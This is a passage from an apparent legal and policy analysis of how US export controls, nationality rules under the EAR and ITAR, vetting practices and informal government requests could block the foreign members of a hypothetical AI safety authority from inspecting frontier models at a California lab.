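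A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. An official on each side had now supported the story, which makes the request fairly credible, though both spoke anonymously. The companies declined to comment, the White House did not reply, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

The official's claim about "every" model seems to conflict with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra. Both could be true if American agencies finished testing Astra before OpenAI shared it with the institute. On that reading, the White House wanted American agencies to test first but did not object to British testing afterward.

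Letting one reviewer go first can still shut out the others if the release date does not move. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get access to the new models. If it had to wait for the American review, it could no longer find a problem before the public had the models. The safety authority in California would have the same difficulty if the host state's agencies examined each checkpoint first while training continued. Its members would eventually get access, but perhaps too late for a halt to help.

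It is also unclear whether the request is why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in the United States. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model. Politico reported more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Politico's story came more than three weeks after the release, and Stan's and Kelly's accounts of the story do not date the request. A link is plausible, because Anthropic had announced that it was coordinating with the government on who else could use Mythos 5.1. But the company could also have acted on its own initiative after its experience with the June order.

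### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, again allowing American developers to give the institute early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The careful word "retain" let him avoid admitting that the institute had lost anything. The Telegraph credited his lobbying for the change.

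Narayan's statement supports the report of a reversal but does not fully confirm it. His example was Gemini, which Google makes, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models the institute was testing, so his statement does not show whether either company had started sharing again or whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

Asked how long the access would last, he also cautioned that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Five weeks later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute's access had been under threat and still depended on the goodwill of the labs.

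### An order and a request

The June letter was a legal order that barred individuals by nationality. Its text was published, and the company could apply for licences or wait for a court to rule on the customer's lawsuit. Under a similar order, the lab in California would know which of the seven members were affected, and two could keep working.

The September episode concerned a foreign overseer as an institution, so the nationality of the institute's staff did not matter. An American working there would have had to wait with her British colleagues. The White House reportedly made a request rather than an order. If a host state asked the California lab to keep a model from its safety authority, even the US citizen would lose access. The members would have no licence decision to challenge and might not know about the request.

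The lab could refuse in principle, but it might find that difficult after the June letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases. Anthropic had faced this kind of pressure before the letter. Duncan reports that officials had considered export controls over a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked the company's access, and the administration held off.

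## Does using a model without seeing its weights count as an export?

The June letter required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although people who use these models over the internet never receive the weights. Safety staff do much of their testing the same way, by sending prompts and reading the answers. If prompting a model counts as an export, the lab in California may need a licence before the British member can send it any prompts. Otherwise, she can do much of her job without one.

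Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked what exactly the export was supposed to be: the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself. Lutnick named the two models in his letter but did not explain how using a model transfers it to the user. His order seems to depend on an argument like this:

1. The model is technology subject to the EAR.
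2. When the model answers a foreigner's prompt, the company releases that technology to the foreigner.
3. Commerce may therefore require a licence.

The claim about answering prompts is the weakest part, but the other two steps also have problems.

### Is the model technology?

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) summarizes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is correct, though incomplete, since closed models on US soil are subject to the EAR.

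Calling the model "technology" is a further claim. According to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology has to be information for developing, producing or using some item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. The definition contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, so it can't have been written with frontier AI in mind.

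Of all the parts of the system, the weights best fit the definition of technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". But the weights stay on the company's servers when a user sends a prompt, so classifying them as technology does not show that the user receives any.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the EAR's exclusion for widely disseminated software. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could download it, so this defence works only if use counts as dissemination. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that using a model does not release anything, although lawyers can plead both. The defence would not help the authority in California, because the models its members most need to test are still unreleased.

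### Does answering a prompt release the model?

A release has to reveal technology or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. As Harvard Law Review recounts, BIS also said that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The State Department took the same position that year on technical data about military items. Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-Export, Retransfer* calls this a notable change, because the department had previously treated theoretical access as a release.

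A user sees the prompt and the answer, but not the weights, the architecture or the source code. In one respect this is less than potential access, because a technician with the password to a controlled file could open it at any time, while the British member could not open the weights file through a chat window.

BIS has also issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing that support the same conclusion. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the EAR do not cover the service of letting customers store data or run programs on a provider's computers, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) explains that, on this reasoning, only the customer could be an exporter.

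The second opinion, from January 2011, is titled "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" in BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions*. Export Law Blog found "no clear victor" after either opinion. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) warned that the two opinions covered only a limited range of situations.

The third opinion covers the situation closest to using an AI model. In 2014 somebody asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all of an application's features without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and can do everything he could with a copy on his own hard drive. According to DeButts (2014), BIS concluded that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not count as exporting it to them. The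 same reasoning seems to apply to a language model.

These opinions have limits. The National Law Review pointed out that a cloud provider can still export technology by supplying manuals, instructions or consulting services. If the California lab gave its overseers a technical guide to the model's internals, that might be a release even if using the chat window was not. Unlike Photoshop, a model can also explain how to do things when asked. The 2014 opinion concerns access to software and leaves open what happens if the output contains controlled information.

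### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate remote access and require licences for it, much as it does for exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network connection from a different location. The item must be subject to US jurisdiction, and the Commerce Secretary must find that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

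BIS would hardly need this power if using a controlled item over a network were already an export. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both draw that conclusion. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that current "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access (Associated Press, 2026). BIS also lobbied for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

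This is good evidence of how people understood the law, but it does not settle what the law means. Legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already has, and courts are often reluctant to infer much from a bill that never passed. The bill's supporters were also mostly worried about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres, not about people querying a model.

The government could point out that BIS went ahead without the bill. The November 2026 rule that removed the entry for weights also restricts remote access to advanced chips, which WilmerHale calls a significant exception to the earlier cloud guidance. But the licence requirement still attaches to hardware. The National Law Review says it applies to chips and related items destined for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries, including China. Jones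 Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it covers remote computing used to train or supply models for such companies. That comes closer to model access, but the rule still does not require a licence for a person who only prompts a model.

BIS may also still agree with its older guidance. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule, and says it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for parts of it.

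The Remote Access Security Act has stalled. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), and four senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version. The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill as referred to the Senate Banking Committee, and it had not become law by mid-November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

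Another bill may still achieve some of its purpose. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act includes restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips. Neither account mentions limits on prompting models. The defence bill had not yet passed.

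If Congress enacted the Remote Access Security Act, the overseers could face new restrictions even inside the United States. The bill's definition of remote access depends on the distance between the user and the item and does not require a border between them. The British member would be accessing the weights remotely if the lab kept its servers in another state, though perhaps not if they were down the corridor. A frontier lab would probably keep most of its servers outside its offices, so whether BIS could restrict her access would often depend on whether the Commerce Secretary found a risk.

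### Could somebody copy the model from its answers?

The government could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a group sends a model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. It could argue that if enough answers let a rival rebuild the model, a company that supplies answers is gradually handing the model over. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this danger, because it has repeatedly warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way.

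The government may have had this in mind in June. Hoefer mentions a report that officials worried that a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos might distil it. But the report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials never raised the issue.

Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing a model's answers to object code. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. If handing over object code is not a deemed export despite that risk, it is hard to see why answering a prompt should be one because the answers could be used to distill the model.

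The comparison is strongest for overseers in California, because sending object code abroad is still an export. It also relies on an express exception, which BIS could have made for practical reasons that do not apply to AI. But a distilled model has its own weights and may have a different architecture, so its makers have learned to reproduce much of what the original does without learning the original's weights.

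Distillation also cannot easily justify requiring a licence for the first prompt, because the answer to one question about a bug in a program reveals almost nothing about how to rebuild the model. A rule aimed at distillation would more naturally limit the number of queries or restrict what people may do with the answers.

A volume limit could still apply to the safety authority. The authority's members would probably run automated tests with many thousands of prompts, and this traffic might resemble an attempt at distillation. The lab could reduce the risk by keeping the model's answers on its own servers and letting the members study them there.

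### Are the answers themselves technology?

Rozenshtein suggests an argument that does not depend on whether users receive the model. The EAR control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and the information necessary for developing them. If a model tells a foreigner how to build such software, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and the company has obviously released it.

This is the better legal argument, but it supports a narrower control. That control would not cover recipes, translations or already-public instructions. Whether an answer needed a licence would also depend on what it helped someone build and on the user's country.

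Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter does not fit this theory. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning individual outputs or saying which controlled items they would help people develop. An answer the model has not yet written is also only potentially accessible, and BIS has said that potential access is not release. Rozenshtein acknowledges that a ban on all foreign use would need the further argument that the model's safeguards are too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

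Safety staff are in a worse position than ordinary users. They try to get dangerous answers, often with the safeguards switched off, so an argument based on weak safeguards applies more strongly to them. If the British member gets the model to write a new hacking tool, the lab may have released controlled technology to her. The lab cannot be sure in advance, because it does not know what the model will write. It could have someone who is not a foreign person screen the answers first, but the screener would then decide how much of the evidence she saw.

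### Could Commerce require a licence anyway?

Even if answering a prompt is an export, it needs a licence only if some rule requires one. Because the list entry for weights is gone, Commerce would probably have to rely on an end-use rule or an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters for semiconductor exports to particular recipients in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

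Is-informed letters also do not expand the meaning of "export". Harvard Law Review concludes that if model access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict it for foreigners inside the United States. The Review then considers sanctions law as another basis, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the emergency powers statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

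There is also no published standard for deciding which models are dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer distinguishes two tests. The narrower one restricts a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do, while the broader one restricts any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic preferred the narrower test, since it said other public models could do much the same as Fable 5. That test would give a safety authority little protection, because the authority would often be examining models more capable than any yet released.

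A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's software team included Canadians working in Canada, who could no longer use the models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

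According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were protected informational materials, which is at least arguable according to the Harvard Law Review.

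Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal and does not mention any ruling on the arguments. Commerce had removed Legion's reason to continue by withdrawing the order, and a future government could end a challenge to a similar order the same way.

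The Next Web's report on the suit also says that the order cut off the UK AI Security Institute in June, while the institute was evaluating the models.

### Five things safety staff do

The table applies these arguments to a British member working at the lab in California. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, and activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The cloud opinions predate both kinds of safety work on language models, so the table's entries for fine-tuning and activations are inferences from the older guidance.

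| Task | Is it a release? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Unlikely for the model, arguable for some answers | She uses the model without receiving it, but an answer could contain controlled technology |
| Fine-tune through an interface | Unlikely | She supplies examples, while the original and altered weights stay on the lab's servers |
| Read internal activations | Arguable | She sees part of how the model works and may be able to calculate some of its weights |
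| Hold the weights | Clear, if weights are technology | She has the information needed to run a copy |
| Read the training code | Clear | It is source code, and reading it reveals it |

The lab may not need a licence today for either of the clear releases. But if BIS imposed a licence requirement on the weights or the training code, the lab would struggle to argue that she had not received them.

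Fine-tuning resembles the service in the 2009 opinion, because the customer supplies data and the provider's computers run a program on it. The answer would change if she could download the modified weights, or even a small file recording the changes. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, making its later answers more likely to contain controlled information.

Activations are harder to classify because they can reveal much more about the weights than answers do. Many steps inside a language model multiply a list of activations *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list, *y* = *Wx*. Someone who records *x* and *y* precisely can solve for *W* once she has as many independent examples as the table has columns. A table with 8,000 columns requires 8,000 examples, which a few dozen pages of text might supply because the model does this calculation separately for each word or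 part of a word.

This method would recover the model's own weights, whereas distillation produces an imitation. BIS could reasonably call a full record of the activations a release, even if she had not yet calculated the weights from it. The number and size of the recorded lists could also disclose architectural details that the lab keeps secret. BIS would have a much weaker case if the lab showed her only a chart of which internal features were active when the model lied to a tester.

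The French official in Paris could probably send prompts on the same terms as her British colleague, since the cloud opinions do not depend on the user being in the United States. But sending her the weights, the training code or perhaps a full record of activations is an ordinary export.

A cautious lab might therefore let the authority's foreign members only prompt and fine-tune the model. They could test its behaviour quite thoroughly, but they would have to rely on the lab, or on the two members who are not foreign persons, to confirm that the model behind the interface was the one the lab was training.

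## Whose nationality counts, and is nationality a good test of risk?

If BIS required a licence to show foreigners a frontier model's weights or training code, but exempted the nationals of a few allies, the lab in California would have to decide which country each of its foreign overseers belonged to. This is easy for the British member, who has never been a citizen of anywhere else. But the two main sets of US export rules give different answers for the Canadian who also holds Iranian citizenship and for the Indian who has settled in Britain.

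### The most recent status

In *§ 734.13 Export*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a "most recent" test that assigns each foreign person only one country. BIS explains that this is normally the country where the person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residence.

The Canadian member was born Iranian and is still an Iranian citizen, but BIS would treat her as Canadian because she acquired that citizenship later. BIS would treat the Indian member as British because she obtained permanent residence in Britain as an adult. A temporary British work visa would not have had that effect.

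The lab therefore needs to know which statuses its overseers hold and when they obtained each one. If the British member became a permanent resident of Brazil, she would then count as Brazilian, and she might lose access to a model she had been inspecting for a year. A Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada would count as Canadian. The lab could not learn much from either change about whether the person was likely to pass on secrets.

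If a person's status is uncertain, BIS asks exporters to consult it and looks beyond the dates to the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. Its example is someone who may be involved in prohibited activities, such as missile or nuclear work. If the lab learned that the Canadian member had once advised an Iranian missile programme, BIS might decide that her stronger ties were to Iran.

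### Every citizenship a person has held

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items, assign nationality much more broadly than the EAR do. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*, releasing "technical data" (roughly what the EAR call technology) to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person "has held or holds" citizenship, and to any country where she is now a permanent resident.

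The law firm WSGR gives the example of a Haitian who becomes a Canadian citizen. The EAR treats him as only Canadian, but the ITAR treats him as both Canadian and Haitian. By the same reasoning, the ITAR would treat the Canadian member of the authority as also Iranian, and the Indian member as both Indian and British. The Canadian member could not change this by giving up her Iranian citizenship, because the ITAR counts past citizenships too.

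In February 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting past citizenships and past residence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the department reasoned that a release to someone should not automatically count as an export to a country where they were formerly a citizen. The department does not seem to have adopted the proposal. Boston College's *Key Definitions* still gives the old test, and in June 2026 the regulations still contained a phrase that the proposal would have deleted. The change would have helped either member only if she gave up her original citizenship.

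The ITAR could matter to an AI lab even if its models are not military items, because some of the models' answers might be. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, points out that a lab cannot always know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. This problem is most likely to come up when safety staff test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and those tests are also the most likely to justify a halt.

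### How many votes remain

The table below applies both nationality tests to the same hypothetical licence requirement. The lab needs a licence for every country except NATO and EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. The State Department uses this list of allies in an ITAR exemption (eCFR, *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*). The table assumes that nobody has granted a licence, that members without access stop voting and that members hold only the citizenships already mentioned.

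| Member | Country under the EAR test | Access? | Countries under the ITAR test | Access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Not a foreign person | Yes | Not a foreign person | Yes |
| Chinese-born US permanent resident | Not a foreign person | Yes | Not a foreign person | Yes |
| British citizen on a visa | Britain | Yes | Britain | Yes |
| Canadian and Iranian citizen | Canada | Yes | Canada, Iran | No |
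| Indian citizen, permanent resident of Britain | Britain | Yes | India, Britain | No |
| Chinese citizen on a visa | China | No | China | No |
| French official in Paris | France | Yes | France | Yes |
| Votes remaining | | 6 | | 4 |

The EAR test excludes only the Chinese citizen. The other six can still order a halt, but with at most one dissenting vote instead of two. The ITAR test also excludes the Canadian and the Indian, which leaves the authority one vote short. A lawyer's choice between two definitions of nationality could decide whether the authority can order a halt.

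The real ITAR could leave even fewer members, because exporters often need approval to share technical data with allied nationals as well. But once the State Department has authorised a foreign organisation to receive unclassified technical data, the organisation can share it with some of its employees without further approval. This rule expressly covers international organisations.

The simpler version of this exemption covers regular employees who are nationals exclusively of the listed allies, so it would not help the Canadian, the Indian or the Chinese member. If domestic law prevents an organisation from using that version, a second one lets it rely on either a host-government security clearance or its own screening plus a non-disclosure agreement. The organisation screens for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a salary,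 and nationality alone does not disqualify an employee.

The Indian member could probably pass such a screening, which would bring the authority back to exactly five votes. The Canadian would have a harder time if she regularly visited relatives in Iran, and an official on the Chinese government's payroll would have little chance. A body in California probably could not use this second version, because the State Department wrote it for foreign recipients whose laws stop them asking employees about nationality. Officials on loan from their governments also may not count as the authority's employees.

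### Could the lab just hire Americans?

A lab would probably break the law if it tried to avoid all this by giving sensitive safety work only to US citizens. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship, immigration status or national origin when hiring, firing or recruiting. An employer may restrict a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it, but neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains a hiring requirement.

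The US arm of the law firm Clifford Chance made this mistake in 2017. According to the Justice Department, it refused to consider non-citizens with permission to work, or dual US citizens, for 36 positions on a document review project. ArentFox Schiff's *It's Complicated* reports that the firm was trying in good faith to comply with the ITAR. In the settlement, it agreed to pay a $132,000 penalty and lost wages to three people it had removed.

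It is easy to see how a cautious firm could go wrong here. It reads that the ITAR count every citizenship and concludes that an American with a second passport is a problem. But the test applies only to foreign persons, and a US citizen is never one. Under that firm's policy, the authority could have lost even its American member if she had a second nationality. (A settlement is weaker evidence of the law than a court ruling, although the department's guidance takes the same position.)

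The lab may still ask its staff about citizenship to find out whether it needs a licence. The Justice Department advises asking only people whose jobs involve controlled items, telling them why, and keeping these questions separate from the check on whether they may work in the United States. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after it combined the two checks and required permanent residents to show foreign passports, according to the department. The department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes a March 2026 case in which a manufacturing and distribution company promised to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person.

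These laws help some members of the authority much more than others. BIS exempts "protected" people from the deemed export rule, using a category from the same statute that bans citizenship discrimination. The people with the strongest claim against a citizens-only policy are therefore mostly those who don't need a licence anyway, such as the Chinese-born permanent resident. The British member on a visa probably has much weaker protection. If her government appointed her, the lab may not have made a hiring decision that she could challenge.

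The penalties also give employers a reason to exclude foreign nationals. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, puts the maximum civil fine for an EAR violation at roughly $374,000 or more, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Clifford Chance's penalty for the whole project was about a third of the maximum civil fine for a single violation. Upadhyay advises employers to restrict access until they have worked out whether they need a licence. That is sensible for an ordinary employer, but an overseer who has to wait for the analysis may miss the training run.

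### Why a government might still use nationality

The US government has considered a much broader nationality rule. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. There are some reasons for such a ban.

The best argument for using nationality as a test of risk is that a state can put pressure on its own citizens. In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from working in the national laboratories. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports their argument that vetting is not enough because Chinese security laws force citizens to help the intelligence services. This argument does not assume that the citizens are disloyal. An honest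 overseer with parents in China might receive a threat she could not resist, and a vetting interview a year earlier would not have revealed any problem.

China also treats its AI experts as strategic assets. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, citing Bloomberg, reported in May 2026 that some people working on AI at private companies needed permission before travelling abroad. In August, Channel 24's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу* reported that further rules, mainly affecting staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, would take effect on 15 September. These restrictions show that Beijing is willing to control what individual AI researchers do and can do so while they are in China, although restricting travel is different from ordering someone to spy.

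Insiders have also stolen AI technology. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. Ding was building his own AI company in China when he took them. His case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable material from a leading lab, but weaker evidence for the scenario the senators describe, in which a government pressures a reluctant citizen.

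Nationality is also easy to check. A lab can look at a passport and a residence permit in a few minutes, and two labs with the same documents will usually reach the same answer. Checking contacts and loyalties takes skilled people, whom governments do not always have. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) describes a Pentagon office with two people to oversee the vetting of 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. The Pentagon responded by looking for software to do the screening.

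### What nationality misses

Citizens steal secrets too. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI were American-born officials with security clearances who did enormous damage by selling secrets to Moscow. A rule that controls only foreign persons would not have covered either of them.

The rule also doesn't account for ties that people keep after their legal status changes. The Chinese-born permanent resident on the authority and the Chinese citizen on a visa may have parents in the same city. If Beijing can threaten one of them through her family, it can threaten the other, yet the permanent resident sees everything while the visa holder needs a licence. Permanent residents may on average have more to lose because they have built their lives in the United States, but some arrived last month, and some visa holders have lived there for a decade.

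The government has known about this weakness since at least 2007, when the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel set up by the Commerce Department, recommended that officials also consider a person's country of birth, earlier citizenships, and past and present activities. BIS still uses the most recent status. The committee's approach would catch more of the ties that matter, but it would make access harder for people like the Canadian member, whom the simpler rule lets through.

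How much a nationality rule reduces theft depends on how much theft rates differ between groups. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of them from a country that pressures its citizens abroad. If one in 200 of that group would steal secrets, compared with one in 1,000 of everybody else (these numbers are invented), the lab should expect 1.0 thieves in the group and 0.8 among the rest. Excluding the group would prevent a little over half of the expected theft, but also shut out 199 honest people. If the group's rate were one in 20, excluding them would prevent more than 90% of the expected theft.

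So whether nationality is a good test of risk depends heavily on the difference in rates, and the public evidence about that difference is poor. Convictions are rare, and investigators look harder at some groups than at others. During the China Initiative, a programme of the first Trump administration, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all of the charges, according to Military Times. A count of accusations from that period would greatly exaggerate the risk.

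The loss from excluding foreign nationals is easier to estimate, because so many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, though the available figures measure slightly different things.

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by Khawam and Schnabel | Leading US-based AI researchers who were born or educated abroad, July 2023 | About 70% |
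| MacroPolo, cited by Khawam and Schnabel | Authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, who took their first degree in China | 38%, up from 29% five years earlier |
| Carnegie Endowment, cited by Channel 24 | Leading Chinese AI researchers still in the United States six years after a first study | 87 of 100 |

The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) adds that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI training were born abroad and that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups.

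None of these figures gives the share of foreign persons, the group a deemed export rule would affect. Many people who were born or educated abroad have since become permanent residents or citizens, and Channel 24 notes that many of the Chinese researchers are US citizens or were born in the United States. The figures also do not separate safety researchers from everyone else, and Khawam and Schnabel say the companies do not publish their own numbers. The share of foreign persons among frontier safety staff is probably substantial, but a precise percentage would be a guess.

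The case for keeping foreign researchers is mostly about competition. Khawam and Schnabel warn that a hostile policy would send them to rival countries, above all China, which recruits actively. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* likewise argues that pushing out Chinese talent could squander the American lead. A safety authority has a different reason to worry, because few people can examine a frontier model well enough to challenge the engineers who built it. If a member state's only such expert is barred because of their nationality, its government may have to send someone who cannot tell whether the lab's answers make sense.

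### Vetting people one at a time

Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs judge individuals by their contacts and conduct, and investigate them more thoroughly as their access becomes more dangerous. Labs would do this under a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence contractors and universities have used such plans for decades.

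Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests for cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear dangers would go through a review of substantive contacts like the one in the ITAR. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through a process closer to a US government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuing checks and questions about foreign influence and money problems. The lab would also log prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, since a log of opened files would miss information that a model generated on request.

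Almost everything the safety authority does falls into the two stricter groups. That seems reasonable, and it is practical because the authority has only seven members. The Pentagon struggled because it had so many people to check. A few good investigators could vet seven overseers thoroughly and distinguish a Canadian who phones her grandmother in Iran from one who consults for a company there.

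The proposal would not help every member. It does not replace licences where the EAR or the ITAR require them. The authors point out that the exceptions for nationals of partner countries have no equivalent for Chinese nationals, and that the State Department has a policy of denying them ITAR licences. They expect that labs may have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests while letting them use the models for other work. That compromise is tolerable for an ordinary researcher, but an overseer could have to vote on whether a model is too dangerous without seeing the evidence of danger.

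Vetting also fits employees better than officials. Investigators vet an employee to find out whether a foreign government secretly influences her. If China were a member state and had appointed the Chinese member, she would work for a foreign government openly, and her salary would be a substantive contact. Vetting could not remove that tie, so the member states would have to decide what she could report home.

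Another question is who does the vetting. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that orders an investigative report on someone from an outside company must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the federal government could hold the sensitive information itself and give the lab only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists vetting help among the services that security agencies may offer AI companies.

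That would be useful to a lab hiring engineers, but it would give the host state a say over which overseers could inspect the lab. A member who received a bad recommendation might never learn what was in her file. Foreign governments would have to trust that Washington had judged their appointees, including those most likely to vote for a halt, on security grounds alone.

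## By what routes could a host state shut out the authority's members?

A bad vetting report is only one way to keep an overseer away from a model, and probably not the easiest. US law offers at least seven others. Some require an official to decide against the member, while for others it is enough that an official does nothing. The table compares them for the lab in California. (Sanctions on the members personally, which the United States has used against officials of the International Criminal Court, would be an eighth.)

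| Route | Who decides | How soon it takes effect | Must the government publish it? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New control-list entry | BIS, normally after consulting other departments | Usually months to write, then as soon as BIS publishes it | Yes | None within BIS; narrow grounds in court |
| Is-informed letter | BIS or the Commerce Secretary | On receipt | No | Doubtful within Commerce; narrow grounds in court |
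| Refusal or delay of a licence | BIS, with the Defense, Energy and State departments | At once, since the lab may not share anything while it waits | No | To the head of BIS after a refusal; practically none for delay |
| Restrictive licence conditions | The same departments | When BIS issues or revises the licence | No | To the head of BIS |
| Informal request to the lab | Any official the lab does not want to offend | When the lab agrees | No | None, because there is no formal decision |
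| Visa refusal | A US consular officer | At once | No | Almost none |
| Classification as secret | An official with classification authority | At once | No | Internal challenge, mainly by people already cleared to see the information |

### Rules, letters and requests

A new control-list entry is the most visible route, because BIS has to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It can still come without warning. The National Law Review notes that a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China took effect without prior notice or public comment. For AI models, Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq suggests that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items with no permanent entry yet.

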